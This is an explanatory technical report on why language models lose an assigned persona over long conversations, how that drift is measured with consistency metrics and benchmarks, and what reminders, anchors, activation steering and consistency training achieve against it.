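# Training language models to keep a specified persona and values through long conversations

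## What consistency training is and why models need it

Consistency training is further training that helps a language model keep a specified persona or set of values through a long conversation. Developers use it because models tend to follow written instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models play patients in counselling sessions, as stand-ins for real people. After a few kind replies from the therapist, a model instructed to play someone with clinical depression would begin to write as a thriving and cheerful person.

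They report seeing sudden recoveries but do not say how many. They did measure contradictions in general. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters played the patient, a second model judged that about a third of its lines conflicted with the description of the patient. Real patients can improve, but not within three messages, and a counselling system trained on simulated patients who recover that quickly could wrongly learn that a little sympathy is enough to treat depression.

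### The basic terms

A model's *profile* is the persona, values, or both that a developer configures it to keep. The developer usually writes the profile into the *system prompt*, which contains instructions for the model's behaviour and comes before the conversation. A *turn* is one message by one speaker, so a question and its answer make two turns. Some studies instead count *rounds*, which are normally two turns each. *Drift* occurs when the model's behaviour moves away from its profile as the conversation proceeds.

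A chat model has no memory of the conversation apart from the text it receives. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write this as

$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$

where $r_t$ is the model's reply in round $t$, $p$ is the system prompt, $h_{t-1}$ is everything that both speakers have written so far and $u_t$ is the user's new message. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During a conversation $p$ and $\theta$ stay fixed while $h$ grows, so whatever causes drift has to work through the growing history. A prompt writer can change only $p$. Training changes $\theta$.

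The *context window* is the most text a model can take in at once, counted in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. When a conversation outgrows it, the software around the model has to cut the history, summarise it or fetch the relevant parts from a separate store, as Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn conversation. A profile could be lost in that process, but most of the drift that researchers have measured begins long before the window is full.

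### What developers want from it

Consistency training can have either of two aims. One is to make the model keep whatever profile the prompt sets, such as a grieving widower or a pupil who learns best from diagrams. This training has to cover many profiles, or the model will learn only one of them. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, generated 100 different patient conditions. The other aim is to make a single profile the model's default, so that no prompt has to set it. This is called *character training*.

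Every commercial chat model has already had some character training, a process that *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes. In initial training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it can then continue a text in the voice of almost any character. The later stages, together called *post-training*, teach it to play one character in particular: a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. This can conflict with training it to play other characters, because the more firmly post-training fixes the friendly assistant, the further the model may have to move from it to play, for example, a convincing depressed patient.

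The harm drift does depends on how the model is used. When an assistant is meant to behave in a particular way, the loss can be hard to notice. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor that starts giving answers instead of asking questions, even though the answers may be correct. Users return to a companion character for its personality, which drift can erode. In research that uses models to simulate people, drift spoils the data. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), who simulate students with ADHD in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, point out that a usability test becomes meaningless if the simulated beginner starts to respond like an expert.

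The training itself comes in three main kinds, which differ in what the model learns from.

- In *supervised fine-tuning* the model learns from example replies, which it practises reproducing.
- In training on *preference pairs* it learns from comparisons between a better and a worse reply to the same conversation, and the training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.
- In *reinforcement learning* it learns from scores on replies or whole dialogues that it has generated itself, and it becomes more likely to produce what scored well.

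The best-known form of reinforcement learning in chat models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses a second model, trained on human ratings to predict what people prefer, to score replies. Consistency training can instead score replies on how well they fit the profile.

### From speaker vectors to system prompts

Dialogue models had trouble keeping a consistent persona before large chat models existed. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) describes a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation that gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, in answer to nearly identical questions. It was 16 years old in one reply and 18 in the next. Such a model picks the most likely reply, which is a kind of average over everyone in the data. The paper's remedy was a *persona embedding*, a list of numbers for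 each speaker that the model learned from that speaker's messages and used in generating every word. This made replies more consistent, but nobody could read the numbers or write a new persona by hand. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the numbers with plain text. For its PersonaChat dataset, crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each ("I am a vegetarian. I like swimming."), and pairs of workers then played them in 10,907 conversations, most of them quite short. Large chat models can follow a persona description in the system prompt even if it was not in their training data. Unlike the Twitter model, which never had a stable persona, they usually start in character and lose it later.

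### How quickly models drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this loss in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds (sixteen turns), each under its own system prompt. One copy was being tested and the other stood in for the user. At each round, the researchers took the conversation so far, replaced the user's latest message with a preset probe question, and had the tested copy answer it. A few lines of code scored the answer between 0 and 1. If the system prompt demanded French, the score was the probability, according to a language-detection program, that the answer was in French. The benchmark has 100 system prompts in five categories: multiple-choice answers, the character of the speaker, answer formats, facts to remember and languages.

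Across 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, each copy followed its own system prompt less as the rounds went by. It also gradually began following the other copy's instructions, which it could infer only from the way that copy wrote. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 declined less, but its score for following its system prompt still fell by 10%.

Scoring by code makes the test cheap to run and repeatable, but limits it to behaviour that code can check. Speaking French, for example, is very different from being depressed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also object that when two models talk to each other, the effect of length mixes with the effect of the partner. They avoided this by giving seven models the same stock of user messages over more than 100 rounds, while each model played characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The characters still faded, and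 they faded faster when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. Characters faded less in larger models, but still faded somewhat in the largest.

Newer models still drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found drift across model families, though the amount varied widely. Leins and colleagues tested prompting remedies on four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 28-turn conversations, and none of the remedies eliminated drift.

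### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed three main explanations: that attention to the prompt weakens, that post-training pulls the model back towards its default assistant persona, and that the model imitates its own recent turns. None has conclusive support, and they can all be true at once.

A model's attention to its system prompt can weaken over a long conversation. *Attention* is the set of weights a model assigns to all earlier tokens before it writes the next one. The weights add up to 1 and govern how much each part of the text influences what comes next. Li and colleagues summed the weights on the system prompt and tracked this share, $\pi$, through 12 conversations. It stayed almost level within a turn but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had simply spread its attention evenly over a growing text, $\pi$ would have fallen a little with each new token,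 whoever wrote it. Their mathematical explanation, which holds for a simplified model, is that the model's own words stay close to the region of its internal space that the prompt already occupies, while the user's words extend into new regions.

They say this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. The link is even looser because the published attention curve comes from a single component of a 7-billion-parameter model, while the drift scores come from different models, one of which, LLaMA2-chat-70B, is ten times as large. Their better evidence is an intervention on the 70-billion-parameter model. *Split-softmax* replaces $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and shrinks the remaining weights so that the total is still 1. With $k = 0.5$, a prompt that received a quarter of the attention now receives half. The model then kept to its prompt better but scored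 lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. So attention to the prompt does influence drift, but it is harder to say whether the decline in attention starts the drift, because extra attention to the prompt would probably help whatever the cause.

The explanation does fit the results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, in which the character description lost influence over the models' responses even though it never left the context window. Each model's longest dialogue history was between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and the smallest context window was 131,000.

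The same experiments offer the best behavioural evidence that personas drift towards the default assistant. As the rounds passed, the models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from those of the character and towards those of the same model with no persona. The researchers also extracted the groups of words that distinguished persona replies from ordinary ones, and found 41% fewer of them by the last round. The default may not actively pull the models back, since it is also what would remain if the prompt lost influence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest something similar, that accumulated dialogue dilutes the persona description and the model's strong prior habits take over. Abdulhai and colleagues blame RLHF more directly, for making models too cheerful to play unhappy people. This could plausibly explain the cured patient, but they did not test it.

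Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant drifts as well. They identified a direction in the internal activity of three open models that tracks how assistant-like the model is, and measured it through conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt. The models stayed in the assistant's range in coding and writing sessions, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Their position along this direction depended mostly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation, and much less on their position a turn earlier. Because the default shifts so easily with the topic, it is unlikely to be a fixed point that every conversation returns to.

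**Imitation of the model's own turns.** A model's earlier replies are part of the history it reads, so it can repeat its own lapses. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in 150 real conversations, models leaned too heavily on their own past replies in roughly 14% of turns. In one, the user moved a story to a new setting and the model confused the new setting with the old one. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how an early misreading of a task persists even after the user supplies enough information to correct it. It also cites experiments in which deleting the model's own replies from the history recovered much of the lost accuracy.

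These findings concern ordinary chat and task accuracy. Extending them to personas is a reasonable inference, but it also implies that a history full of in-character replies should hold a persona in place. That may partly explain why the interviewed characters lasted longer than those that had to provide recipes.

The other speaker belongs on the list too, as LLaMA2's tendency to take up its partner's instructions suggests. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate for 20 turns. They found that each model settles into a characteristic style when it talks to a copy of itself, and that some models draw their partners towards their own style. In an extreme example from a transcript printed by Abdulhai and colleagues, a model playing a woman from West Virginia copies its partner's sentence about the parks of Duluth, Minnesota,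 word for word. The two then repeat the sentence to each other almost unchanged, which makes it impossible to tell whether each is imitating its partner or itself.

Li and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because models learn from continuous text and from feedback on single exchanges, but then have to work in open-ended dialogue. They did not test this explanation, but it is the main argument for training on long conversations instead of relying on better prompts. They also report a small piece of evidence that training can help. LLaMA2-7B gave a larger share of its attention to the system prompt after RLHF than before, although the share still declined as the conversation went on.

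## Specifying the profile and measuring whether it is kept

A developer can tell whether training has reduced drift only if the profile is specific enough for a reply to contradict it. Almost any polite reply fits "Marta is a warm, down-to-earth person", but a reply about her husband's plans for dinner clearly contradicts "Marta is a widow who lives alone in Porto".

### Writing a profile that can be tested

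*Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing* (Peng and Shang, 2024) recommends that each statement in a profile contain only one fact about the character. The sentence about Marta would become three statements: she is a widow, she lives alone, and she lives in Porto. A developer can then see which one a reply contradicts. A template also helps the writer notice gaps in the profile. *AdaMARP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses seven headings for a fictional character: identity and appearance; personality and psychology; speaking style; abilities, interests and achievements; social and historical context; personal history; and relationships.

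To test the profile, the writer also has to decide what would violate each statement and what change would be reasonable. That depends on whether the statement is a fact, a matter of style, a preference or a value. The example here is Marta, an invented character whose profile has one statement of each kind.

| Kind | Statement | Violation | Legitimate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | She lives alone. | She complains about her flatmate. | She decides during the conversation to take in a lodger. |
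| Style | She speaks in short, dry sentences. | She answers a casual question with three gushing paragraphs. | She speaks more gently to a friend who is grieving. |
| Preference | She does not eat meat, because she dislikes the taste. | She says she has always loved steak. | She tries a friend's stew and finds it better than she expected. |
| Value | She tells friends the truth about serious matters, even if it hurts them. | She praises a friend's reckless business plan to keep him happy. | She thinks better of the plan after he shows her a signed order. |

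The legitimate changes all have a cause in the conversation. The reason behind a statement matters too. If Marta avoided meat because she objected to killing animals, that objection would be a value, and eating the stew out of curiosity would violate it.

A judge that has only a short description of a persona must guess which changes are acceptable. Abdulhai and colleagues print a transcript in which a model plays Henry, a construction manager who hides his frustration behind humour and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. Henry brushes off the therapist for several replies. After repeated gentle questions, he admits that he is afraid people will find out he is less "put together" than he pretends. The judge marked only that line as inconsistent, although many therapists would call it progress. The profile could have made clear whether the admission was acceptable by including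 a statement such as "Henry may admit to a fear if the therapist keeps asking, but he soon changes the subject."

Qi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, build this distinction into the profile by separating identity traits, which should stay fixed, from a psychological state that should develop with the conversation history. They argue that treating the whole persona as fixed leads to either robotic repetition or severe drift.

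The profile should also cover what the character does not know. Peng and Shang asked a model playing Spartacus to recommend books on C++, and it recommended some in the manner of an experienced warrior. They counted this as faithful because nothing in the profile ruled it out. When they added a statement that Spartacus knows nothing about modern technology, the resulting model replied that it could not help.

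Adding statements to a profile makes it easier to test but can make it harder for the model to follow. Peng and Shang found that a 7-billion-parameter model played their invented spy, Eve, most faithfully with five to seven statements in its prompt. Current large models handle long profiles much better. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used profiles with hundreds of attributes, and the best model still acted on the tested traits in 84.7% of tasks. Developers training a small model should probably keep the profile short, or at least check whether the later statements have any effect.

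### Testing values through choices

Asking the model about its values is a weak test, because a model playing Marta will almost certainly agree that she values both honesty and kindness. The two conflict only in some situations, such as when a friend proudly shows her a bad business plan in which he is about to invest his savings. The profile therefore has to make clear which value takes priority and in which situations. Marta's profile limits the priority of honesty to "serious matters", so a tester can write one case in which she should warn her friend about the plan and another in which she need not criticise his haircut.

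Huang and colleagues use a procedure that works for values as well as other traits. They pick a trait and a contrasting one, then write an everyday task that never names the trait but in which the two would lead to different choices. Reviewers also check whether a model could pass without using the profile. This check is especially important for values because a model's default assistant persona already favours honesty and kindness. If the alternative to honesty is plainly bad, a model that no longer follows Marta's profile will still choose correctly. Running the same test without the profile shows how much of the score comes from the default persona.

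A model should also keep its values under some pressure. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tests personas against appeals to authority, what others think, emotion, urgency, a favour owed and a relationship. For example, the friend could tell Marta that his bank manager loves the plan or that he must sign tonight, but neither is a good reason for her to praise it.

### Three measures of consistency

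Abdulhai and colleagues define three measures, all using a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's replies. In their formulas, $J(x, y)$ is 1 if the judge labels $y$ consistent with $x$ and 0 otherwise. The measures include only the lines of the speaker under test, written $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T$, so $T$ lines normally correspond to about $2T$ turns.

*Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that fit the prompt $P$, which contains the profile:

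$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$

*Line-to-line consistency* compares each line with the speaker's earlier ones:

$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$

The first line has nothing before it, so the sum starts at the second. The minimum runs over every earlier line $r_i$, so a single conflict gives the new line a score of 0.

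*Question-answer consistency* uses $K$ questions about the profile, which the model answers after every line:

$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{I}[J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k}) = 1]$

Here $a_k$ is the correct answer to question $k$ according to the profile, $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ is the model's answer after line $t$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the judge finds that the two match and 0 otherwise. Abdulhai and colleagues used five multiple-choice questions for each persona.

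Suppose that a model playing Marta produces these five lines in a conversation. The table omits the other speaker's turns.

| Line | Fits the profile | Fits all earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "My husband died last spring. I live alone now." | 1 | – |
| 2. "My sister comes on Sundays. I cook beans. I never touch meat." | 1 | 1 |
| 3. "Last Sunday I ate half a roast chicken." | 0 | 0 |
| 4. "I was an only child." | 1 | 0 |
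| 5. "I have always loved a good steak." | 0 | 0 |

Three of the five lines fit the profile, so prompt-to-line consistency is 3/5, or 0.6. Line-to-line consistency is 1/4, or 0.25. Only the second measure detects that line 4 contradicts line 2, because the profile does not mention siblings. Line 5 agrees with line 3 but scores 0 because it conflicts with line 2.

For the third measure, suppose the model is asked after each of the five lines whether Marta lives alone and whether she eats meat. It answers the first question correctly every time but the second only after lines 1 and 2, so it scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The real score could easily be higher, because Abdulhai and colleagues leave the persona's background in the prompt when they ask the questions. A model can therefore look up that Marta does not eat meat straight after describing the chicken, and the measure may show what the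 model can still report about its profile even when its dialogue has stopped following it.

Now suppose the model ignores the profile from the start. It plays Klaus, a married butcher from Munich, and every line fits Klaus and contradicts Marta. Prompt-to-line consistency is 0/5, but line-to-line consistency is a perfect 4/4 because it compares the speaker's lines only with each other. Leins and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own study, which scores later behaviour against the persona's behaviour at the first checkpoint. If the persona is already wrong at that checkpoint, a remedy that keeps it wrong can look successful.

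A model can contradict its assigned profile while staying consistent with itself. When Llama-8B chatted as an assigned character, it averaged 0.619 on prompt-to-line consistency, which measures agreement with the profile, but 0.992 on line-to-line consistency, which measures agreement among its own lines. In one of the conversations that Abdulhai and colleagues print, the character is Ethan, who comes from Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery. In his first line, he says he grew up in the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue charity, and he talks about that charity for the rest of the conversation.

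The prompt-to-line judge marked Ethan's first two lines as inconsistent and passed the other three, for a score of 0.6. It is given each line without the conversation around it, and a remark about wilderness education fits a man who loves the outdoors. Only the earlier lines show that the remark is about a job he does not have. This measure can also miss drift, especially when a false claim comes early and later lines build on it. A judge given both the profile and the conversation would be more likely to catch it.

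### Why line-to-line scores rise with length

Abdulhai and colleagues measured consistency in conversations of different lengths, up to 300 lines. For Llama and Mistral models, prompt-to-line consistency gradually fell as conversations grew longer, but line-to-line consistency rose. The researchers suggest that the models become less consistent with the prompt, but that the inconsistent lines generally agree with one another.

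This does not follow from their formula. Suppose a speaker keeps to the profile for $m$ lines and then switches permanently to a different character, so that every later line conflicts with at least one of the first $m$. Each of those later lines scores 0, and their agreement with one another cannot help, because the formula takes the minimum. If the first $m$ lines are consistent with each other, the overall score is

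$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{m-1}{T-1}$

With $m = 5$, this falls from 0.44 for a conversation of 10 lines to 0.07 for one of 60. The explanation would work if the formula averaged over earlier lines instead. The score would then rise from 0.59 at 10 lines to 0.78 at 60, if each drifted line conflicted with all five faithful ones and agreed with the rest.

Other patterns of drift do not produce a rise either. A speaker who starts as Klaus scores 1 at every length. A speaker can also break a part of the profile that has not yet come up. If Marta praises steak before she has mentioned food, she contradicts no earlier line and her score does not fall.

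One possible explanation is that later lines become bland. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that persona replies grow more like ordinary assistant replies in long dialogues. A line such as "Thank you for sharing that" contradicts nothing, and enough such lines would raise the average. The judge may also miss distant conflicts. It receives the whole history in one request and lists any earlier lines that clearly conflict with the new one, rather than comparing lines pair by pair as the formula implies. This probably becomes harder as the history grows.

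A developer can test the second possibility by planting contradictions at known distances. The developer might give the judge two conversations with "I never touch meat" at line 2, and put "I have always loved a good steak" at line 5 in one and line 55 in the other. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) uses a related method to test judges of persona. It takes replies that fit a personality profile and alters them across traits, so the tester knows the correct verdict in advance. Without such a check, a rising line-to-line score is poor evidence that a model has become more consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues also conclude that the measure is unreliable on its own, and they used prompt-to-line consistency for training.

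### Relevant and irrelevant statements

Bland replies can pass the prompt-to-line consistency check too. In another printed conversation, the judge passed a line that mostly thanked the other speaker for sharing her passion for nature. It didn't contradict the profile, but almost any character could have written it.

Peng and Shang deal with this by treating statements differently depending on whether they are relevant to the user's message. A relevant statement is an *active constraint*, which the reply should reflect. An irrelevant statement is a *passive constraint*, which the reply only has to avoid contradicting. If someone asks Marta what she would like for dinner, her dislike of meat is active and her home in Porto is passive. She can order the beans without mentioning Porto, as long as she does not claim to live in Lisbon.

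For a user message $q$, a reply $r$ and a profile statement $s$, the probability that the reply satisfies the constraint is

$P(q, r \mid s) = P_g(s, q)\,P_h(s \models r \mid q) + (1 - P_g(s, q))\,P_h(s \not\models \neg r \mid q)$

$P_g(s, q)$ is the probability that the statement is relevant to the message. $P_h(s \models r \mid q)$ is the probability that the reply follows from the statement, and $P_h(s \not\models \neg r \mid q)$ is the probability that the statement does not contradict the reply. Peng and Shang trained two small classifiers on GPT-4's labels to estimate these probabilities. Adding up the results for all the statements gives the expected number of constraints the reply satisfies.

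This total still favours bland replies. If 2 statements out of 30 are relevant, a reply that touches on none of the 30 still satisfies the 28 irrelevant ones. Peng and Shang therefore subtract the score of a completely neutral reply. The neutral reply then scores 0, one that reflects both relevant statements scores 2, and one that reflects both but contradicts an irrelevant statement scores 1.

When a statement is certainly relevant, the case that matters most, the formula gives 0 both to a reply that avoids the subject and to one that flatly contradicts the statement. Marta scores the same for ordering steak as for changing the subject. Anyone using this score to detect drift should count contradictions of relevant statements separately.

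The scores agreed closely with human ratings of three invented characters, but Peng and Shang tested only single questions and answers. In a long conversation about food, Marta's dislike of meat could be relevant to ten replies in a row, and she would score higher by mentioning it every time. A version for long conversations would need to credit what the character has already made clear.

### Which traits hold

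AgentPersonaBench measures how models act when given a profile. Huang and colleagues gave 20 models 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits, in four settings: surveys, chats, websites and desktop applications. For example, a model given a vegan persona picks dishes from a list in the survey and orders a meal on the website. In the chat, a scripted assistant repeatedly tempts it to eat animal products, with suggestions such as "just one salmon night". Code checks most of the results, and a model judge grades the free text in chats.

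The median pass rates across the models show large differences between kinds of trait.

| Trait | Survey (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Attitude to risk | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Worldview | 82.4 | 59.3 |
| Food | 81.2 | 49.3 |
| Media | 85.1 | 49.0 |
| Sports | 66.7 | 34.4 |

Values about what motivates a character or how much risk it accepts hold fairly well. Worldview, which the benchmark also classes as a value, drops by 23 percentage points, and food and media preferences drop by more than 30. One plausible reason is that a model treats a taste as something a polite person would give up when pressed. Some of the failures would then look like ordinary agreeableness, which is another reason for the profile to state how firmly the character holds each preference.

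The tasks differ between settings, so these figures do not isolate the effect of chatting. Huang and colleagues also compared six OpenAI models on 140 single-trait scenarios that existed in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra scored 85.0% in surveys and 85.7% in chats. The much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored 15.7 percentage points lower in chats than in surveys. This comparison pools all the traits, so it cannot show whether scores for food preferences would still fall so sharply. It also does not show drift over time, because the settings differ in much more than length.

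Scores that combine several traits are also easy to misread. GPT-6 Luna passed 74.4% of tasks that tested one trait and 45.7% of those that tested three together. Three independent checks with a 74.4% chance each would all succeed only 41% of the time, so the lower score does not by itself show that the model keeps each trait less well when they are combined. Reporting each trait separately avoids this confusion and shows which part of the profile needs more training.

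### Questionnaires and behaviour

A questionnaire is the easiest way to check a profile, but a good result does not guarantee that the model will behave accordingly. In the matched scenarios, GPT-6 Astra passed the survey for 119 scenarios but failed 17 of those in the desktop application. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 120 and failed 37 of those. Some of these failures may come from difficulty operating the software, but a developer who relied on the survey would miss them whatever the cause.

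*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) compares how a persona describes itself with how it behaves. The persona rates itself on 18 personality items, five times in shuffled order, and the median ratings give a score for each of six traits. The persona then chooses between actions in short scenarios and answers open questions about the same traits. The paper reports how strongly the self-ratings correlate with the scores from each of these two tests.

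A correlation shows whether self-ratings and behaviour rise and fall together across traits, but not whether their levels match. If Marta's behaviour scored exactly one point below her self-rating on every trait, the correlation would still be perfect. Klaus could also score very well, because his behaviour is compared with his own account of himself rather than with the written profile. Comparing both the answers and the behaviour with the written profile, trait by trait, would reveal both problems.

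A questionnaire given during a long conversation could remind the model of its profile and reduce the drift that researchers want to measure. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) avoids this by having the persona answer in a separate copy of the conversation, so neither the questions nor the answers enter the dialogue that continues. In the study, models play people with different ADHD profiles in 3,952 conversations of nine rounds each. After rounds 3, 6 and 9, the persona fills in a questionnaire about its own symptoms. Three model raters, which are not shown the persona's instructions, score its behaviour in the preceding three rounds on an observer's version of the same questionnaire.

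## Finding out what prompts and steering achieve without training

Without changing a model's weights, a developer can repeat the profile during the conversation or adjust the model's internal activity while it writes. Both methods take fewer resources than training. A gain from training is therefore weak evidence that training is needed until the developer has also tested the untrained model with the best of these methods, using the same profile and measures.

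### Repeating the profile

Leins and colleagues compared reminders in 1,200 conversations in which a simulated student with ADHD told a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them from the student. After every four turns, four model judges rated the student's latest messages on 18 ADHD symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

The reminders differed in content and timing. Some repeated the whole persona prompt, while others told the model in two sentences to remember the persona in its system prompt. A monitoring model wrote a third kind afresh each time, comparing the latest ratings with those from turn 4 and explaining which behaviours to correct. On a fixed schedule, reminders came after turns 8, 16 and 24. On an adaptive schedule, they could come after every fourth turn from 8 to 24, but only if the score had moved about 4.3 points from its value at turn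 4.

| Remedy | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Slowing of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full profile, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full profile, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Behaviour-specific instruction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

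The percentages exclude the drop in score before the first reminder. With behaviour-specific instructions, the score fell by 7.7 points in total, but the fitted decline after turn 8 accounts for only 1.6 of them. Because most of the drop came earlier, a developer should start the reminders at the beginning of the conversation.

Adaptive timing brought no reliable advantage, and the adaptive versions of the full profile and the short reminder used more reminders, typically four or five compared with three on the fixed schedule. Repeating the full profile worked somewhat better than repeating the short reminder, but the difference was not statistically significant at either ADHD intensity tested. The 87% figure needs more caution because the monitoring model worked from the same 18 items that produced the final score, so its instructions may have improved performance on the questionnaire more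 than the persona itself.

Repeating the full profile before every reply would be a stronger baseline than any of these, and it is the most important one for training to beat. It is easy to build and would add only the length of the profile to each request. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, so the fixed schedule covered just 3 of the student's 14 replies. When the reminder was the full profile, scores rose by an average of 0.82 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.19 across intervals without one, though the second figure includes the early decline. The researchers also tried five reminders, which helped slightly, but never one before every reply.

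*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in task-oriented conversations levelled off, and that reminders at fixed turns reduced it. The students with ADHD, however, were still drifting at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that the other speaker's requests in a task-oriented conversation may keep reminding the model of its goal, whereas the friend's questions did not remind it of its persona. Developers should therefore test reminders in conversations of the same kind and length as those the model will have in use.

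### Coding sessions and a short anchor

*ContextEcho* tests a reminder for the default assistant persona. Its main comparison uses one real session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which the user took 1,242 turns and the agent 9,643 steps. At 12 points, the researchers copied the session, told the model to set the coding task aside, asked it a question and discarded the copy. In a control condition, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

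A model judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Asked for its favourite programming language, an assistant-like model would say that it has no preferences, while a drifted one might choose Python. The drift gap is the difference between the average scores in the two conditions:

$\Delta = \bar{J}_{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_{\text{session}}$

On five questions related to coding, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30, the study's threshold. The gaps ranged from −0.15 to 1.00. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but it was tested at only one point.

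A gap near zero can mean that a model kept the persona or that it showed little of it to begin with. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the session, so it remained assistant-like. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 and 0.93, so it had little of the measured persona to lose. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Across 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.17 according to the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed better on which models drifted most.

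This drift also looks different from the gradual loss of a character. It appeared early, after a single step in one model, and did not build up over the session. Text from unrelated real sessions caused about the same shift. A remedy for this drift may not work for a persona like Marta, whose details the model has to keep using.

When a session outgrows the context window, coding tools replace the older history with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019). The average gap was 0.17, so this rules out a full reset of the drift, but compaction could still remove nearly half of it.

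The researchers had more success with an *anchor*, a text of about 78 tokens inserted after the history. It tells the model it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and gives a bare one-line command as an example answer. In a test on ten sessions, the anchor raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Inserting exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content, such as unit conversions, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the gain came from the interruption. Giving the instruction before the history and again just before the question produced a score of 2.99.

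The anchor also comes close to giving the model the answers, because it includes a denial of having preferences just before a question about preferences. It raised Opus 4.1's score to 2.77, far above the 0.88 it scored after filler. The anchor therefore did more than reverse drift in Opus 4.1, because it introduced a behaviour that the model had not shown even without the coding session.

The anchor worked better in a recent user turn than in the system prompt for all four Claude models tested. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 3.00 with the anchor in a user turn and 2.57 with it in the system prompt. On Sonnet 5, the anchor's effect lasted for about 100 further messages. This was longer than the effect of the reminders for the students with ADHD, possibly because the anchor stayed in the conversation history and those reminders did not.

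### Steering and capping

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. *Activation steering* changes these numbers while the model writes, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, or *vector*, that corresponds to a trait. It requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not normally give to customers who use a model through an online service.

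Lu and colleagues found the direction that tracks how assistant-like a model is, which they call the Assistant Axis, in four steps:

1. For each of 275 roles, such as a jester or an oracle, the model answers 240 questions under five different system prompts. This gives 1,200 replies per role.
2. A model judge removes replies that do not play the role well enough. The researchers average the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector for each role.
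3. They do the same for 1,200 replies in which the model acts as its usual self.
4. They subtract the average role vector from the assistant vector. The result, $v$, points from the other characters towards the assistant.

The projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the current activations $h$ lie along this direction. *Activation capping* keeps it from falling below a chosen value $\tau$:

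$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit on the projection. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collected replies, which was close to the average for the default assistant. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and used 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

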